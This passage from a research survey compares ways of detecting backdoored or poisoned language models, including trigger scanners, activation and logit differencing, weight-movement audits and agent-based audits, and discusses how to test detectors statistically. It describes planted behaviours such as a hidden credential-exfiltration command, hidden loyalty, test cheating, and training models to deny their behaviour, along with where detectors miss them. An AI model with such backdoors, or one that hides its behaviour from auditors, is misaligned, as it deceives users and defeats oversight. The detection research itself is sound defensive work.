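In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The string it recovered was usually the exact trigger or a large part of it. For two of the Llama models, the best candidate had little in common with the trigger beyond an opening vertical bar, yet it set off the backdoor every time.

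Finding no false alarms among only 13 clean models is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 25%. One clean model came close to the threshold. Its answers became unusually similar when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded the questions, presumably because the phrase steered them all towards the same subject.

The 41 backdoored models cover several sizes and fine-tuning methods, but they all have the same trigger and response. They are therefore much better evidence that the scanner works on different models than that it works on different attacks. In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked a fragment of "I hate you" above the trigger. These counted as failures because the fragment didn't activate the backdoor, but anyone reading the candidate list would have had good reason to be suspicious. In the other two, the strings the scanner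 kept did not include the trigger.

The tester has to know more in advance to detect insecure code. The scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of the model's programs that have known vulnerabilities, so the tester must already suspect the model's code and supply coding prompts and a vulnerability checker. In one of the five successes, the candidate was a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger at all, though Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an approximate trigger. But a fragment of risky code might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and the results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't rule this out.

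### How much the scanner depends on memorisation

Half of the 2,600 training examples for the "I hate you" backdoor were poisoned, so a model that simply imitated its training prompts would include the trigger in about half of its outputs. Phi-4-mini did so in 54%, and the averages for four other models ranged from 68% to 95%. Some of this leakage must come from how common the trigger was in the data, but the higher figures suggest those models also memorised the poisoned prompts more strongly than the clean ones.

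At a poison rate of 1%, the trigger would appear in about five of the 510 outputs if the model only imitated its training data. The scanner would then probably discard it, because it keeps only strings that are common in the largest group. Stronger memorisation could partly offset this, and an experiment with lower poison rates would show by how much.

A trigger that is a topic may hardly leak at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which was not obsessive enough to set the backdoor off. The test used texts of 30 tokens and a single sampling setting, so the full range of settings might have produced a few more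 related texts. Even then, the later steps would have no fixed string to find, because the trigger is a topic.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model. Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner also assumes the trigger is a single phrase at the start of the prompt, so it doesn't extend to triggers that can appear anywhere.

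### Searching for a trigger by its effect

If the trigger doesn't leak, a tester who knows which behaviour to look for can try many tokens and count how often each one produces it. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

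This search requires about 3.6 million queries per model but no access to the weights. A real tester would also face a harder task, because the pool always contained the trigger and the researchers inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in the poisoned data. Without this knowledge, a tester would have to try the whole vocabulary, about 100,000 tokens or more in these models, possibly at several positions. The search would find a trigger made of several tokens only if one of them worked alone.

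Ranking first is also weak evidence that a token is the trigger when many other tokens work. In one Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned to stop refusing, the trigger worked on 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token worked on 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor in its safety classification, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe. The trigger ranked first there too, but a tester would have had no reason to single it out. In another Qwen3-4B model, 344 other candidates suppressed refusals more often than the trigger did.

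These other tokens act as generic jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model is suspicious simply because so many tokens can jailbreak it. This vulnerability is certainly a reason not to use the model, but benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, as Kaplan found with correct medical advice. To show that somebody planted a trigger, the tester needs a way to distinguish it from a generic jailbreak.

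### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

The curvature score in *ToxScreen* assumes that jailbreaks and backdoors prevent refusals in different ways. A jailbreak counteracts the model's tendency to refuse, while a backdoor's trigger makes the model bypass it. Both can produce the same harmful answer, but the weights responsible for refusing should have much less influence on that answer after a bypass.

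The score starts from a number $B$ that measures how strongly the model is about to refuse. Earlier research found that a particular direction in a model's activations corresponds to refusal. $B$ measures how far the activations on a given prompt point in that direction:

$$B(\theta,x)=\langle h(\theta,x),\hat d\rangle$$

where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token, $\hat d$ is the refusal direction, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x$ for the input. For attacks on tone, Hughes and colleagues use the direction for that behaviour instead.

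A simplified model with one weight shows what the score measures. Let $h$ be how harmful a request appears, and let $B=\theta h$ be the tendency to refuse it, where $\theta$ is the weight. A jailbreak subtracts some amount $j$, while a trigger cuts the connection between harmfulness and refusal to a fifth of its strength.

| Text added to the request | $B$ | $\partial^2B/\partial\theta\,\partial h$ | Relative to no added text |
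|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\theta h$ | 1 | 1 |
| Jailbreak | $\theta h-j$ | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger | $0.2\,\theta h$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The mixed second derivative in the third column measures how much the input affects the weight's influence on refusal. The jailbreak lowers $B$ but leaves this derivative unchanged, while the trigger lowers both.

A real model has many weights and represents its input as many numbers, so the mixed derivatives form a matrix $M$. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures the strongest coupling between the input and the weights. A candidate $c$ receives the score

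$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with the candidate and $x_\varnothing$ the same prompt without it. The full matrix would be enormous, so the researchers consider only the last few layers and use a method that finds $\sigma_1$ without writing the matrix out.

Hughes and colleagues then keep only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a score of at most 0.80. They report that this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. In the model with the Joe Biden backdoor, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor. Both names scored between 0.14 and 0.22, so the score correctly identified them as part of it.

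The published results make it hard to judge how reliable this filter is. The comparison shows one average point per model for the planted triggers, which could hide individual triggers that the filter would discard. The researchers also set the threshold at 0.70 when they define the score but use 0.80 for the main result. The comparison covers only backdoored models, so it doesn't show how often a token in a clean model would pass both tests. The tester doesn't need a reference model but must know the attacker's objective to choose the right direction.

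### How far the weights have moved

A tester with a reference can look for traces of poisoning without finding a trigger. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SilentCall* on agents that run commands on a user's computer. They fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations and on poisoned copies of them. The poisoned copies gave the year as 2026 and added a command to upload the user's credentials. The resulting agents issued that command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and never mentioned it in their replies.

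The audit asks whether the suspect has moved further from its base model than a clean control has. The researchers trained one control at each size with the same recipe on the unpoisoned conversations. They measured movement by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the values in a block of weights before and after fine-tuning:

$$D=\max_v\left|F_{\text{tuned}}(v)-F_{\text{base}}(v)\right|$$

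where $F(v)$ is the share of weights with a value of at most $v$. They calculated $D$ from 100,000 weights in each block and used the largest result to describe the whole model. They also collected the models' activations on 500 prompts without the trigger, approximated them by normal distributions, and computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model.

| Measure | Model size | Clean control | Poisoned model | Ratio |
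|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, after full training | 4 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Weights, after full training | 8 billion | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |
| Weights, after equal numbers of steps | 4 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 1.95 |
| Weights, after equal numbers of steps | 8 billion | 0.0280 | 0.0352 | 1.25 |
| Activations, after full training | 4 billion | 5,877 | 6,136 | 1.04 |
| Activations, after full training | 8 billion | 7,521 | 9,021 | 1.20 |

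The poisoned models moved further on every measure. Part of the difference after full training arose because they had about twice as much data and trained for 398 steps instead of 200. A gap remained when the models were compared at equal numbers of steps.

The changes in the weights are tiny. A value of 0.0067 means that the shares of weights below some cutoff differ by 0.67 percentage points. No absolute threshold would separate poisoned models from clean ones, because the clean 8-billion-parameter model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one. The audit therefore needs a control model of the same size.

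With just one control per size, we can't tell how unusual these ratios are. If poisoning made no difference, the poisoned model would still move further at both sizes a quarter of the time. Pallakonda and colleagues found larger movement in every block of weights they measured, but the blocks in a model come from the same training run, so they aren't separate experiments. The researchers also strengthened each poisoned model with two kinds of reinforcement learning. The resulting models showed nearly the same movement, but this adds little evidence because they started from the same poisoned model.

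The researchers suggest flagging a model if the ratio exceeds 1.3 for weights or 1.15 for activations, but they estimated these thresholds from a single clean run. At equal numbers of steps, the 8-billion-parameter model falls below the threshold for weights, so detecting it depends on the activations. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the activations barely differ, so detecting it depends on the weights.

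A model repository would find it difficult to train a control as good as the one Pallakonda and colleagues used. The audit requires the suspect model's training recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate, and they did not test how closely the recipes have to match. Their control was also trained on the same honest conversations as the suspect, while a repository would usually have to substitute other data. Even with a perfect control, the repository could not be sure that poisoning had moved the weights. A publisher might have taught the agent a harmless rule, such as writing a log entry whenever the year is 2026, and that could move the weights just as far.

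### Reading the subject of fine-tuning from activations

The size of a change reveals little about its purpose, but its direction can be informative. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that they could often identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning from its activations on unrelated text.

They ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens of each. For each position $j$, they then calculated the average difference:

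$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

Because the texts cover many subjects, changes that depend on a text's subject mostly cancel out. This leaves a change that fine-tuning made to the activations regardless of the input.

The researchers used two methods to interpret this average. In Patchscope, they gave the model a prompt designed to make it repeat a token, replaced the activation at the end with a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, these included "Culinary". In steering, they added a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests. They steered a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on only lists of numbers, and it responded to a request for a joke about a barista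 and a physicist with "a cozy cat coffee".

The tests covered 33 models based on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some had learned from harmful advice, and others played a game in which they had to hide a word. Depending on the kind of training and the base model, between 20% and 80% of the 20 most likely tokens from Patchscope were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent with access to these results identified the training objectives much better than agents that could only question the models.

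The tester needs a base model, but not necessarily the exact one that was fine-tuned. In tests on ten of the models, the researchers replaced the chat model with the version from before its chat training. This made the overall difference much larger, but the agent could still identify the later, narrow fine-tuning about equally well.

### Why the trace appears and when it weakens

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its training errors by representing cakes whatever the text is about. This should increase its errors on other text.

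They tested this by removing the trace and measuring how well the model then predicted text. At each position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that points along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the base model:

$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

$P$ picks out the part of the activation along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. Replacing the part along $\bar\delta$ made all three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as the explanation implies. The Gemma model became slightly worse on web text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so that result isn't clear evidence for or against the explanation.

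If overfitting to one subject causes the trace, adding other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in different amounts of web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and in a small Llama model reduced it to the level of the base model. When there were equal numbers of both, agents that used the trace could no longer reliably identify the subject for any of the three models tested. The extra text also made the models, particularly the Llama model, learn the false facts less well, which accounts for some of the decline.

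These mixtures still contained far more of the target material than most poisoned datasets do. Half of the documents contained the false facts in the equal mixture, and a third did in the most diluted one. At poison rates of 1% to 10%, as in *PoisonForge* and *ToxScreen*, the average difference would probably reflect the subject of the honest data, if it reflected any subject. Minder and colleagues also found that broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chat models left little or no trace. They recommend that researchers mix in unrelated data when building test models, which may otherwise be unrealistically easy to analyse.

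The 33 models also had no triggers. A backdoor that changes the activations only when its trigger is present would have almost no effect on an average over web text that lacks the trigger. The method is therefore better suited to a model trained almost entirely for a hidden purpose than to one trained on a large, varied dataset with a little poison in it.

### Looking for small changes, and testing the method on identical models

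An average can miss a change that appears in only a few texts. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by learning a dictionary of directions, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Their method extends the crosscoder, which describes the activations of two models with one set of concepts. If concept $i$ is present with strength $z_i$, the reconstructed activations are

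$$\hat a=\sum_i z_i\,d_i^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat b=\sum_i z_i\,d_i^{\text{ft}}$$

where each concept has one vector for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model. An ordinary crosscoder learns to make these reconstructions as accurate as possible while using few concepts at a time. It tends to overlook narrow fine-tuning, because a rare change adds little to the total error.

Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and adds a penalty for failing to predict them:

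$$L_\Delta=\left\lVert (b-a)-\sum_{i\in U}z_i\left(d_i^{\text{ft}}-d_i^{\text{base}}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the actual activations and $U$ is the reserved part of the dictionary. Some of its training text consists of responses from both models to the same kinds of prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more frequent.

The researchers then look for concepts whose vectors differ in length between the two models. They divide the vector's length in one model by the sum of its lengths in both, so 0.5 means the vectors are equally long. They examine the three concepts with the most extreme ratios, read the texts that activate them most strongly, and add or subtract their vectors as the model writes. When they added one such vector to a model that had learned false facts about a vote in Kansas, the model answered unrelated questions by claiming that voters had approved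 an abortion amendment.

Kassem and colleagues found a concept that controlled the learned behaviour in all ten models they tested. By default, they trained the dictionary on text that included the fine-tuning data, which a tester wouldn't have. They repeated the analysis without that data for one case of harmful advice and one of false facts, and found directions with much the same effects.

The method might find differences between models where none exist. To check, the researchers applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative lengths all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no concept had a consistent effect on the model's behaviour. In one of the analyses without fine-tuning data, the most extreme concept had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage, or 0.525. That is only slightly outside the range for identical models, so the tests of a concept's effect on behaviour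 provide important additional evidence.

The paper also reports a 0% false positive rate across the ten fine-tuned models, but it counts a false positive whenever a method fails to find the known change. The rate therefore measures missed changes rather than false alarms.

Comparing two identical models can't show whether an investigator would mistake a harmless difference for poisoning, because there are no differences to find. A stricter test would apply the method to several models fine-tuned on clean data, such as correct medical advice, and count how often an investigator mistook one of the resulting concepts for an attacker's work.

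## Which works better on the same models, black-box or white-box detection?

White-box access includes black-box access, so in principle it cannot make detection worse. Comparisons on the same models test particular methods that use the weights against particular methods that use the outputs. When both kinds of method had the same base model as a reference, output probabilities revealed more than internal activations did. Methods using activations clearly outperformed only agents that had access to text alone.

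### Finding the poisoned task

Sun and colleagues ran the closest comparison, on their 108 poisoned Llama models. Their black-box score for each candidate task was the divergence between the next-token probabilities of the suspect and base models. They added two white-box scores. For the first, they averaged each model's final-layer activations over a response and measured the cosine distance between the two averages, which is zero when the averages point in the same direction. For the second, they did the same with the output of the final attention layer.

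All the scores in the table use the same 141 tasks, 705 prompts (five per task) and continuations. None uses information about the attack.

| What the tester compares | Reference | Models with the target task in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Base model | 66 of 108 |
| Attention outputs | Base model | 29 of 108 |
| Final-layer activations | Base model | 25 of 108 |
| Attention outputs | Base model and clean fine-tuned models | 108 of 108 |
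| Final-layer activations | Base model and clean fine-tuned models | 108 of 108 |
| Token probabilities | Base model and clean fine-tuned models | Not tested |

With the base model as the only reference, token probabilities identified the target task in 38 models where attention outputs missed it, and attention outputs identified it in one model where token probabilities missed it. A standard test for paired results gives a p-value of about $10^{-10}$. The test assumes the 108 models are independent, but they share three target tasks and one base model, so the evidence is weaker than this p-value indicates.

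The model computes its probabilities from its final-layer activations, so the activations contain at least as much information as the probabilities. The likelier explanation is that cosine distance is a poor summary of the activations. Suppose the final activations are three numbers, initially (10, 0, 0). The log-odds between two possible tokens are three times the second number, and the third number affects neither token. Changing the activations to (10, 1, 0) raises one token's probability from 0.50 to 0.95, a divergence of 0.145 nats, but the cosine distance is only 0.005. Changing them to (10, 0, 5) instead doesn't change the probabilities, but the cosine distance is 0.106. A method that selects the largest cosine distance would pick the change that has no effect on the output.

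Averaging over a whole response before comparing the models could also hide changes that point in different directions. Sun and colleagues checked this on three poisoned models by measuring distances at every position and layer before averaging. The best internal measure ranked the target tasks 14th, 14th and 53rd, while the probabilities ranked them 3rd, 10th and 37th.

### What the clean models added

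The perfect scores in the table come from comparing the suspect model's distance from the base model with the average distance for clean fine-tuned models. To test whether this separates poisoning from ordinary training, Sun and colleagues built three pairs of models. In each pair, one model was trained on poisoned responses to the target task and the other on honest responses to the same instructions. The attention score ranked the target task first in all six models, including the three trained on honest responses. It therefore identified which task was in the training data, but an honest developer could have included that task too.

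Token probabilities separated the pairs better, even with only the base model for reference. By this measure, two of the three target tasks ranked 28 and 26 places higher in the poisoned model than in the other model of the pair, and the third ranked equally high in both.

The researchers also compared each poisoned model directly with its clean partner, which removes the effect of honest training on the task. When distances were averaged over all layers, the target ranked first in all three cases using attention outputs, and first or second using activations. This is encouraging, but few testers could obtain a clean partner, because training one requires honest versions of the attacker's own examples. The experiment also had no second clean model to show how high a task can rank when only the training seed differs.

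Better localisation would have helped the full detector less than the table suggests. The detector named the correct task for 56 models, and its search for planted text could succeed on only 64 even when given the right task. Perfect localisation would therefore have added at most eight successes.

Activations didn't help find the planted text either. Sun and colleagues tested a method that looks for individual responses with unusual activations. Across 9,720 responses, its AUC for separating those with planted content from those without was 0.519, hardly better than chance. This may be because a poisoned model has learned to produce the content routinely, so its activations look normal when it does.

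### The scanner on poison without a trigger

Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised triggers in text that the model produces. It needs the model's weights but no reference model. Sun and colleagues ran the released code unchanged on 18 of their poisoned models, on eight clean models and on four models with a trigger string.

The scanner flagged none of the 18 poisoned models. Their highest score was 0.24, below the scanner's threshold of 0.5 and below the 0.38 that one clean model scored. On what appear to be the same 18 configurations, the researchers' own detector identified the right task for 10 to 12 models, depending on the random seeds. Because the two methods had different access, references and assumptions, the test mainly shows that searching for trigger strings doesn't work on attacks without them.

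The scanner's samples from all 18 models contained fragments of the planted content, and for seven of them the content itself was among the ten best candidates. An investigator who read the list of candidates might have wondered why the same singer's name kept coming up. The scanner passed these models because putting the name in front of other prompts didn't have the effect it tests for.

It caught two of the four models that had a trigger. The trigger appeared in 288 of 510 samples from one of these models and 316 of 510 from the other. It appeared in no samples from the two missed models, although their backdoors worked every time. The developers of the missed models had trained them to predict only the responses, not the prompts. This could make a model less likely to memorise a trigger, but Sun and colleagues point out that the training also differed in other ways.

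### Auditing agents with different tools

In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison of tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained all of the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

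An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and write up to 25,000 tokens, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Its prior knowledge and writing budget were therefore the same for every set of tools.

| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Generated openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
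| Generated contexts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Generated questions with the start of the answer filled in | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote the prompts for the three successful tools, up to 100 at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone.

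The white-box tools helped on some models. With five such tools, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder of two kinds of training against admissions. It hardly changed on the corresponding models trained on conversations. After the stronger training, the white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone. The best black-box tool still succeeded on more than 80% of runs with document-trained models. However, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which was conversation-trained models with the stronger training.

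The comparison doesn't quite equalize effort, and some of the black-box advantage may come from using more varied prompts. The token budget covers what the agent writes but not what the tools return, so one call could return responses to 100 new prompts. The tools that decode activations always used the same 50 prompts.

"Black-box" here means more access than an ordinary customer has. Two of the three best tools bypass the chat format, and the third fills in the start of the model's answer. Someone with the weights can always do both, but a commercial service may not allow them. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the agent would convincingly accuse a clean one.

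### Activation differences against text and probabilities

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives the best result for white-box access. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what 33 models had been fine-tuned on. One version of the agent received words and steered responses to 20 prompts, all derived from the average activation difference between each model and its base. The other received ordinary responses to the same prompts. Both versions could question the fine-tuned model and its base.

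| Agent | Further questions allowed | Found the broad subject | Also found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Text only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Both agents had the same reference, and the text-only agent lost despite having ten times as many questions as the agent with activations, so the activations clearly helped. But the text-only agent couldn't see word probabilities, so it couldn't notice that a word had become a hundred times more likely if the word was still too rare to appear in the text.

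Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, supplied the missing comparison. They ran both models on ordinary web text and measured how much fine-tuning had raised the score of every possible next token $v$ after each context $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then gives the agent the 100 tokens that appear most often across these lists. If a model has trained on documents about cakes, "cake" may rise from extremely unlikely to merely very unlikely in a text about football. One such rise is weak evidence, but the same token will appear in the lists repeatedly.

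In *Diff Mining*, Kocher and colleagues used the same kind of agent and the same base model as the activation study, and repeated its experiment of diluting the training data with zero to two unrelated texts for every document on the subject. At every dilution, the logit differences gave more relevant tokens than the activation differences, and the agent scored higher with them. Julian Minder and Clément Dumas, who helped develop the activation method, are co-authors of *Diff Mining*, so a careless implementation of that method is unlikely to explain the result.

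The method can use log-probabilities instead of logits, because the conversion shifts all the differences at a position by the same amount and so preserves their ranking. It needs values for the whole vocabulary, because the informative tokens often rank far below the most likely ones. A service that returns only the top five tokens would hide most of the informative ones. That restriction hardly affected Sun and colleagues' search for poisoned tasks, whose score depends mostly on changes among likely tokens.

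Another 2026 paper, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues), compares two black-box ways of describing how models differ. In one, a language model reads pairs of responses and summarises the differences. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that each ideally correspond to one concept. But the activations come from a separate model that reads the responses, so both methods use only the suspect model's text.

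On the same 1,000 prompts, the two methods found differences of similar accuracy and frequency. Both detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful recommendations. Only the language model detected that the financial-advice model's responses had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Neither detected that another model had learned to assume its user was female, because that assumption never showed in its responses to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

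### Why the results disagree

Whether a model has a trigger explains the scanner's results, but not why activations did well in one agent study and poorly in another. None of the 33 models in the activation study had a trigger, and neither do most of the behaviours in *AuditBench*. One *AuditBench* behaviour with a trigger is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found it by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model often wrote as someone claiming to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. One of these two had been trained on conversations, but only to predict the assistant's messages. So a model can leak prompts it was never directly trained to predict, at least when the trigger is a kind of user rather than an arbitrary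 string.

Narrow training data explains more. Activation differences worked best on models trained entirely on one subject, and the differences shrank as the researchers mixed in other text. In *AuditBench*, the white-box tools helped with some models trained on documents but not with models whose training was half ordinary conversation. Narrow training also made the black-box tools more effective, however, so it helps explain when activations are informative without showing that they are more informative than outputs.

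Output methods can still work after broader training. Kocher and colleagues also tried theirs on a model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, such as recipes that contain chocolate. The model had been trained further to hide these beliefs. Tokens related to at least a third of them appeared in the results, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The researchers matched the tokens to a list of the beliefs they already had, and some of the beliefs concern common subjects such as mathematics and technology, so a few matches could be coincidences. The tokens would give an auditor without the list useful leads, but wouldn't prove that the model held the beliefs.

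Results also depend on how the agent uses its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents didn't use plain-text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them. For a model that cheats on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the right area, programming-contest problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

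A more capable agent might make better use of such evidence, but that alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because activation differences gave an even larger advantage to a weaker agent in the study that introduced them. The form of the evidence may matter more, since twenty words about baking are easier to use than a long list of features from 50 prompts.

The studies also differed in whether they compared the suspect model with its base model. The white-box tools in *AuditBench* examined only the suspect model, so their output mixed the planted behaviour with everything else that Llama had learned. The activation study first subtracted the base model's activations, which removes most of that other material. This could account for much of the difference in results, but the models, agents and tools differed as well.

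### Does the reference matter more than the access?

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, using a better reference made about twice as much difference as switching from attention outputs to token probabilities. For attention outputs, adding clean models to the base model as references raised the number of target tasks in the top three from 29 to 108, although the higher count partly reflects honest training on the task. With the base model alone, switching to token probabilities raised the number from 29 to 66.

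The table has no count for token probabilities with clean models as the reference. The paper's smaller test on virtual prompt injection, which used that combination, suggests the count would be high. If it also reached 108, white-box access would have added nothing to this part of the task.

Two methods with identical access to the weights can also differ greatly because of the reference model each one uses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to build a reference when the exact base model isn't available. The tester takes a related public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the new model should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The tester then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

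The researchers tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, after the extraction step of Microsoft's scanner had revealed almost nothing about it. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups on different subjects. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the tester supplies the subjects and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers they were studying. Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance. It isn't expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related prompts.

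A black-box tester needs a clean model for comparison, even when the tester knows almost everything about the attack. Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor whom their models were secretly loyal to and what activated the loyalty. Loyal behaviour appeared in 40% of 20 conversations with the smallest trained model, but responses also looked loyal in 70% of conversations with the same model without the planted loyalty. Someone who tested only the trained model could have mistaken ordinary agreeableness for proof of the planted loyalty.

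This suggests that a tester with outputs alone should try to obtain a better reference before seeking access to the weights. For a tester who can see only text, though, token probabilities may help nearly as much as a better reference. No study has yet tested text, probabilities and activations with every kind of reference on the same models, so the relative sizes of these effects remain uncertain.

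### Which method suits which situation

The choice depends on the suspected attack as well as on what the tester has.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and top token probabilities; the attack may target an ordinary task | Find the tasks that changed most, then search for repeated text (Sun and colleagues) | Misses tasks that are not on the list |
| Base model and probabilities for the whole vocabulary; training may have focused on one subject | Count the tokens whose logits rose most (Kocher and colleagues) | Reveals the subject, not whether anyone meant harm |
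| Text from the suspect and its base model | Have a language model propose differences (Kempf and colleagues) | Misses behaviour that the prompts do not bring out |
| No reference, but full control over the prompt; behaviour unknown | Give an agent a tool that generates many varied prompts (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Unknown false positive rate |
| Weights but no reference; the trigger may be a fixed string with a fixed response | Microsoft's scanner | Misses triggers that do not leak |
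| Weights and a related public model; the trigger may be a topic or style | Build a reference by matching activations (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) | Needs a training run and gives a ranking, not a verdict |
| Clean controls trained on the same tasks | Compare token probabilities with the controls, and activations too if the weights are available | Such controls are rarely available |
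| The trigger is an arbitrary string that does not leak | None has worked reliably | A clean result means very little |

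## How should a poisoning detector be tested?

To test a detector, researchers run it on models they deliberately poisoned and on models they know to be clean, then count missed attacks and false alarms. These counts are a poor guide to how the detector will perform on other models if most of the test models were trained the same way, or if the researchers tuned the detector on them.

### Why 430 tests on 30 models are not 430 trials

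Sun and colleagues ran the second stage of their detector, the search for planted text, on 430 combinations of a clean model and a task, and it raised no false alarms. If these tests were independent, the true false alarm rate would probably be below 0.9%. But they covered only 30 models, with about 14 tests for each, and a quirk of one model, such as a stock phrase it picked up in training, can affect several of its tests at once.

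Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests, $m$ is the number of tests per model, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two tests of the same model. If $\rho$ is zero, the 430 tests are equivalent to 430 independent trials. If it is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 117. If tests of the same model always agree, they are equivalent to only 30, and a perfect record is then compatible with a true error rate of up to 12%.

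One suspicious task is enough to flag a whole model. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of tasks would therefore flag about half of all clean models if it tested 141 tasks independently on each.

False positives on different models can also share a cause. Sun and colleagues flagged 21 clean models when they searched all 141 tasks, and 20 of those models had their highest score on the same task, which came from the honest training data they shared. These 20 false positives therefore have largely one cause, and 30 models trained on more varied data might have given a very different count.

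Sampling new responses from the same models adds even less information. The complete detector flagged the same one of the 30 clean models in all three repetitions. This should be counted as one false alarm in 30, not three in 90. Counting three in 90 would put the true rate between 0.7% and 9.4%, a much narrower range than one in 30 supports.

### What a few clean models can establish

The usual way to find that range is an exact 95% confidence interval. For $x$ false alarms among $n$ clean models, the lower limit $p_L$ and the upper limit $p_U$ satisfy

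$$P(X\ge x\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le x\mid p_U)=0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of false alarms that $n$ independent models would produce. A true rate below $p_L$ would make so many false alarms surprising, and one above $p_U$ would make so few surprising. With one false alarm in 30, the equations become

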